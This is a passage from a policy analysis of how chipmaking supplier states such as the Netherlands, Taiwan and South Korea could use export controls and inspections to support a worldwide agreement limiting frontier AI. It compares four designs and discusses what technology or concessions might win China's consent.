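This design could survive a country's departure better than the other designs in one respect, because any one indispensable supplier can stop production. If South Korea left, the Netherlands could still refuse to supply machines and Taiwan could still refuse to supply wafers. But to count chips, inspectors need access to every country that hosts a production step. Without South Korea, the remaining countries could threaten to halt production but could no longer check chip production against HBM output.

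American retaliation is the more serious threat. A country acting alone would struggle to meet Dylan's third condition for leverage, the ability to withstand retaliation for long enough. Four countries acting together would be harder to punish, but they are competitors. If TSMC turned away customers who rejected inspectors, Samsung would be under great pressure to take the orders.

Oversight is also harder to obtain than access. In Leicht's bargain, the middle power helps its ally win the AI race and gets a share of the benefits, so both sides want AI to advance. A country that demands monitoring is asking the United States to accept limits on its own progress. The United States would offer much less in return for that, and might prefer to end its dependence on the supplier.

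There are small signs of political interest. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (10 November 2026) called the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and said that no state, company or international organisation could manage all of them alone. Dutch ministers could cite this language if they wanted to base export licences on AI risk as well as on weapons.

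China would probably find these terms fairer than American ones, because the same conditions would apply in Arizona and Shanghai and the inspectors need not answer to Washington. The suppliers could also offer something China wants, such as reliable parts for its immersion machines. But the United States already claims legal control over much of the equipment, and the MATCH Act would forbid most of the servicing. The middle powers often need American permission to grant China's requests, though not to refuse them.

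### The four designs compared

| Design | Who must agree | If one chipmaking state leaves | What China would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated lists | Makers of each listed item, or all 42 members for Wassenaar's own list | Buyers turn to that state unless American law stops them | Nothing |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Five supplier states | The leaver risks its own supplies, but an American exit would probably end it | Chips, if it accepts safeguards |
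| US-China treaty | The United States and China, then the chipmaking states | Both powers press it to return, and losing Taiwan would cripple monitoring | Limits on American AI and an equal vote |
| Middle-power conditions | Ideally all four smaller chipmaking states | The others can still stop production but no longer count all of it | Neutral terms and perhaps servicing |

Only the US-China treaty would cover Chinese production from the start, but it is the design furthest from current policy. A registry like the one Belfield proposes looks like the best first step. It can start with six companies, and the two more ambitious designs would require a registry anyway. Supplier states could also set it up without settling whether China will eventually join.

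### The hold over China and the need for its consent

Using denial controls to support a worldwide agreement involves a tension that no choice of institution removes:

1. Suppliers have a hold over China only while it wants something they can refuse.
2. A worldwide limit on frontier AI has to cover the chips that SMIC and CXMT help to make.
3. Inspectors can enter those companies' plants only with China's consent.
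4. China will consent only if it expects to gain more than it gives up.
5. To turn their hold into a gain for China, suppliers have to relax the denial.

Huawei's output is still so small beside NVIDIA's that one could reject the second premise for now. But in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be at least half of what NVIDIA makes today, and any serious limit would have to account for it. Years of denial have not persuaded China to accept foreign inspectors, which weakens the case for rejecting the fourth premise and relying on threats.

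The fifth premise requires governments to choose between denying China technology to keep a permanent lead and denying it to gain bargaining power. Selling the technology would defeat the first aim, whatever China promised in return, but the second requires being willing to sell it in return for some concession. The United States has mixed the two. It sold China older chips for commercial reasons and asked for no AI safeguards in return, then tightened its rules just before a summit.

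A retention rule contributes even less. Taiwan's N-2 rule withholds the newest process from every other country, and no buyer can earn an exemption through good conduct. China could not get TSMC's best process anyway, so the rule neither adds pressure on China nor gives negotiators anything to concede. Taiwan could instead let TSMC move newer processes sooner to countries that accept inspectors. That would give the United States a reason to open its fabs to inspection, but it would weaken the silicon shield and offer China nothing.

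### Access to technology as the offer

The natural reply is that suppliers should offer China technology. About 880,000 H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, would match the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output, yet they would make up less than 4% of NVIDIA's output for the year. Chips are also safer to offer than chipmaking machines, because they go out of date sooner and China would have to keep complying to receive new ones.

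Suppliers could deliver in instalments and stop if China turned inspectors away, but the instalments would have to be small. A quarter of the yearly total is 220,000 chips, enough for two training runs of 100,000 chips each, and China would keep those chips if it ended inspections after one such delivery.

Renting computing power avoids this problem because the owner can switch it off. Chinese companies could use chips in Malaysia or Japan under monitoring, in exchange for inspections in China. The American rule of November 2026 instead restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. American negotiators could later offer to lift that restriction as a concession.

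The harder problem is that China may not want what the suppliers can safely offer. China has been trying to escape dependence on a supply that foreigners can stop at any time. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. Beijing would also doubt any American promise, since Washington has already revoked standing permissions it gave to Samsung and SK Hynix, two companies from an allied country. China would probably ask for machines and know-how, which last longer but are the riskiest things for suppliers to hand over.

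China may value limits on American AI more than any of this. If Xi is serious about keeping AI under human control, inspections of the leading American companies would be more useful to China than another shipment of older chips. They would also reassure Beijing that the United States was not using a Chinese pause to pull further ahead. American companies would bear much of the burden, but Washington could make this offer without giving China any machines. Trump's opposition in Shenzhen to global AI rules suggests the United States will not do so soon.
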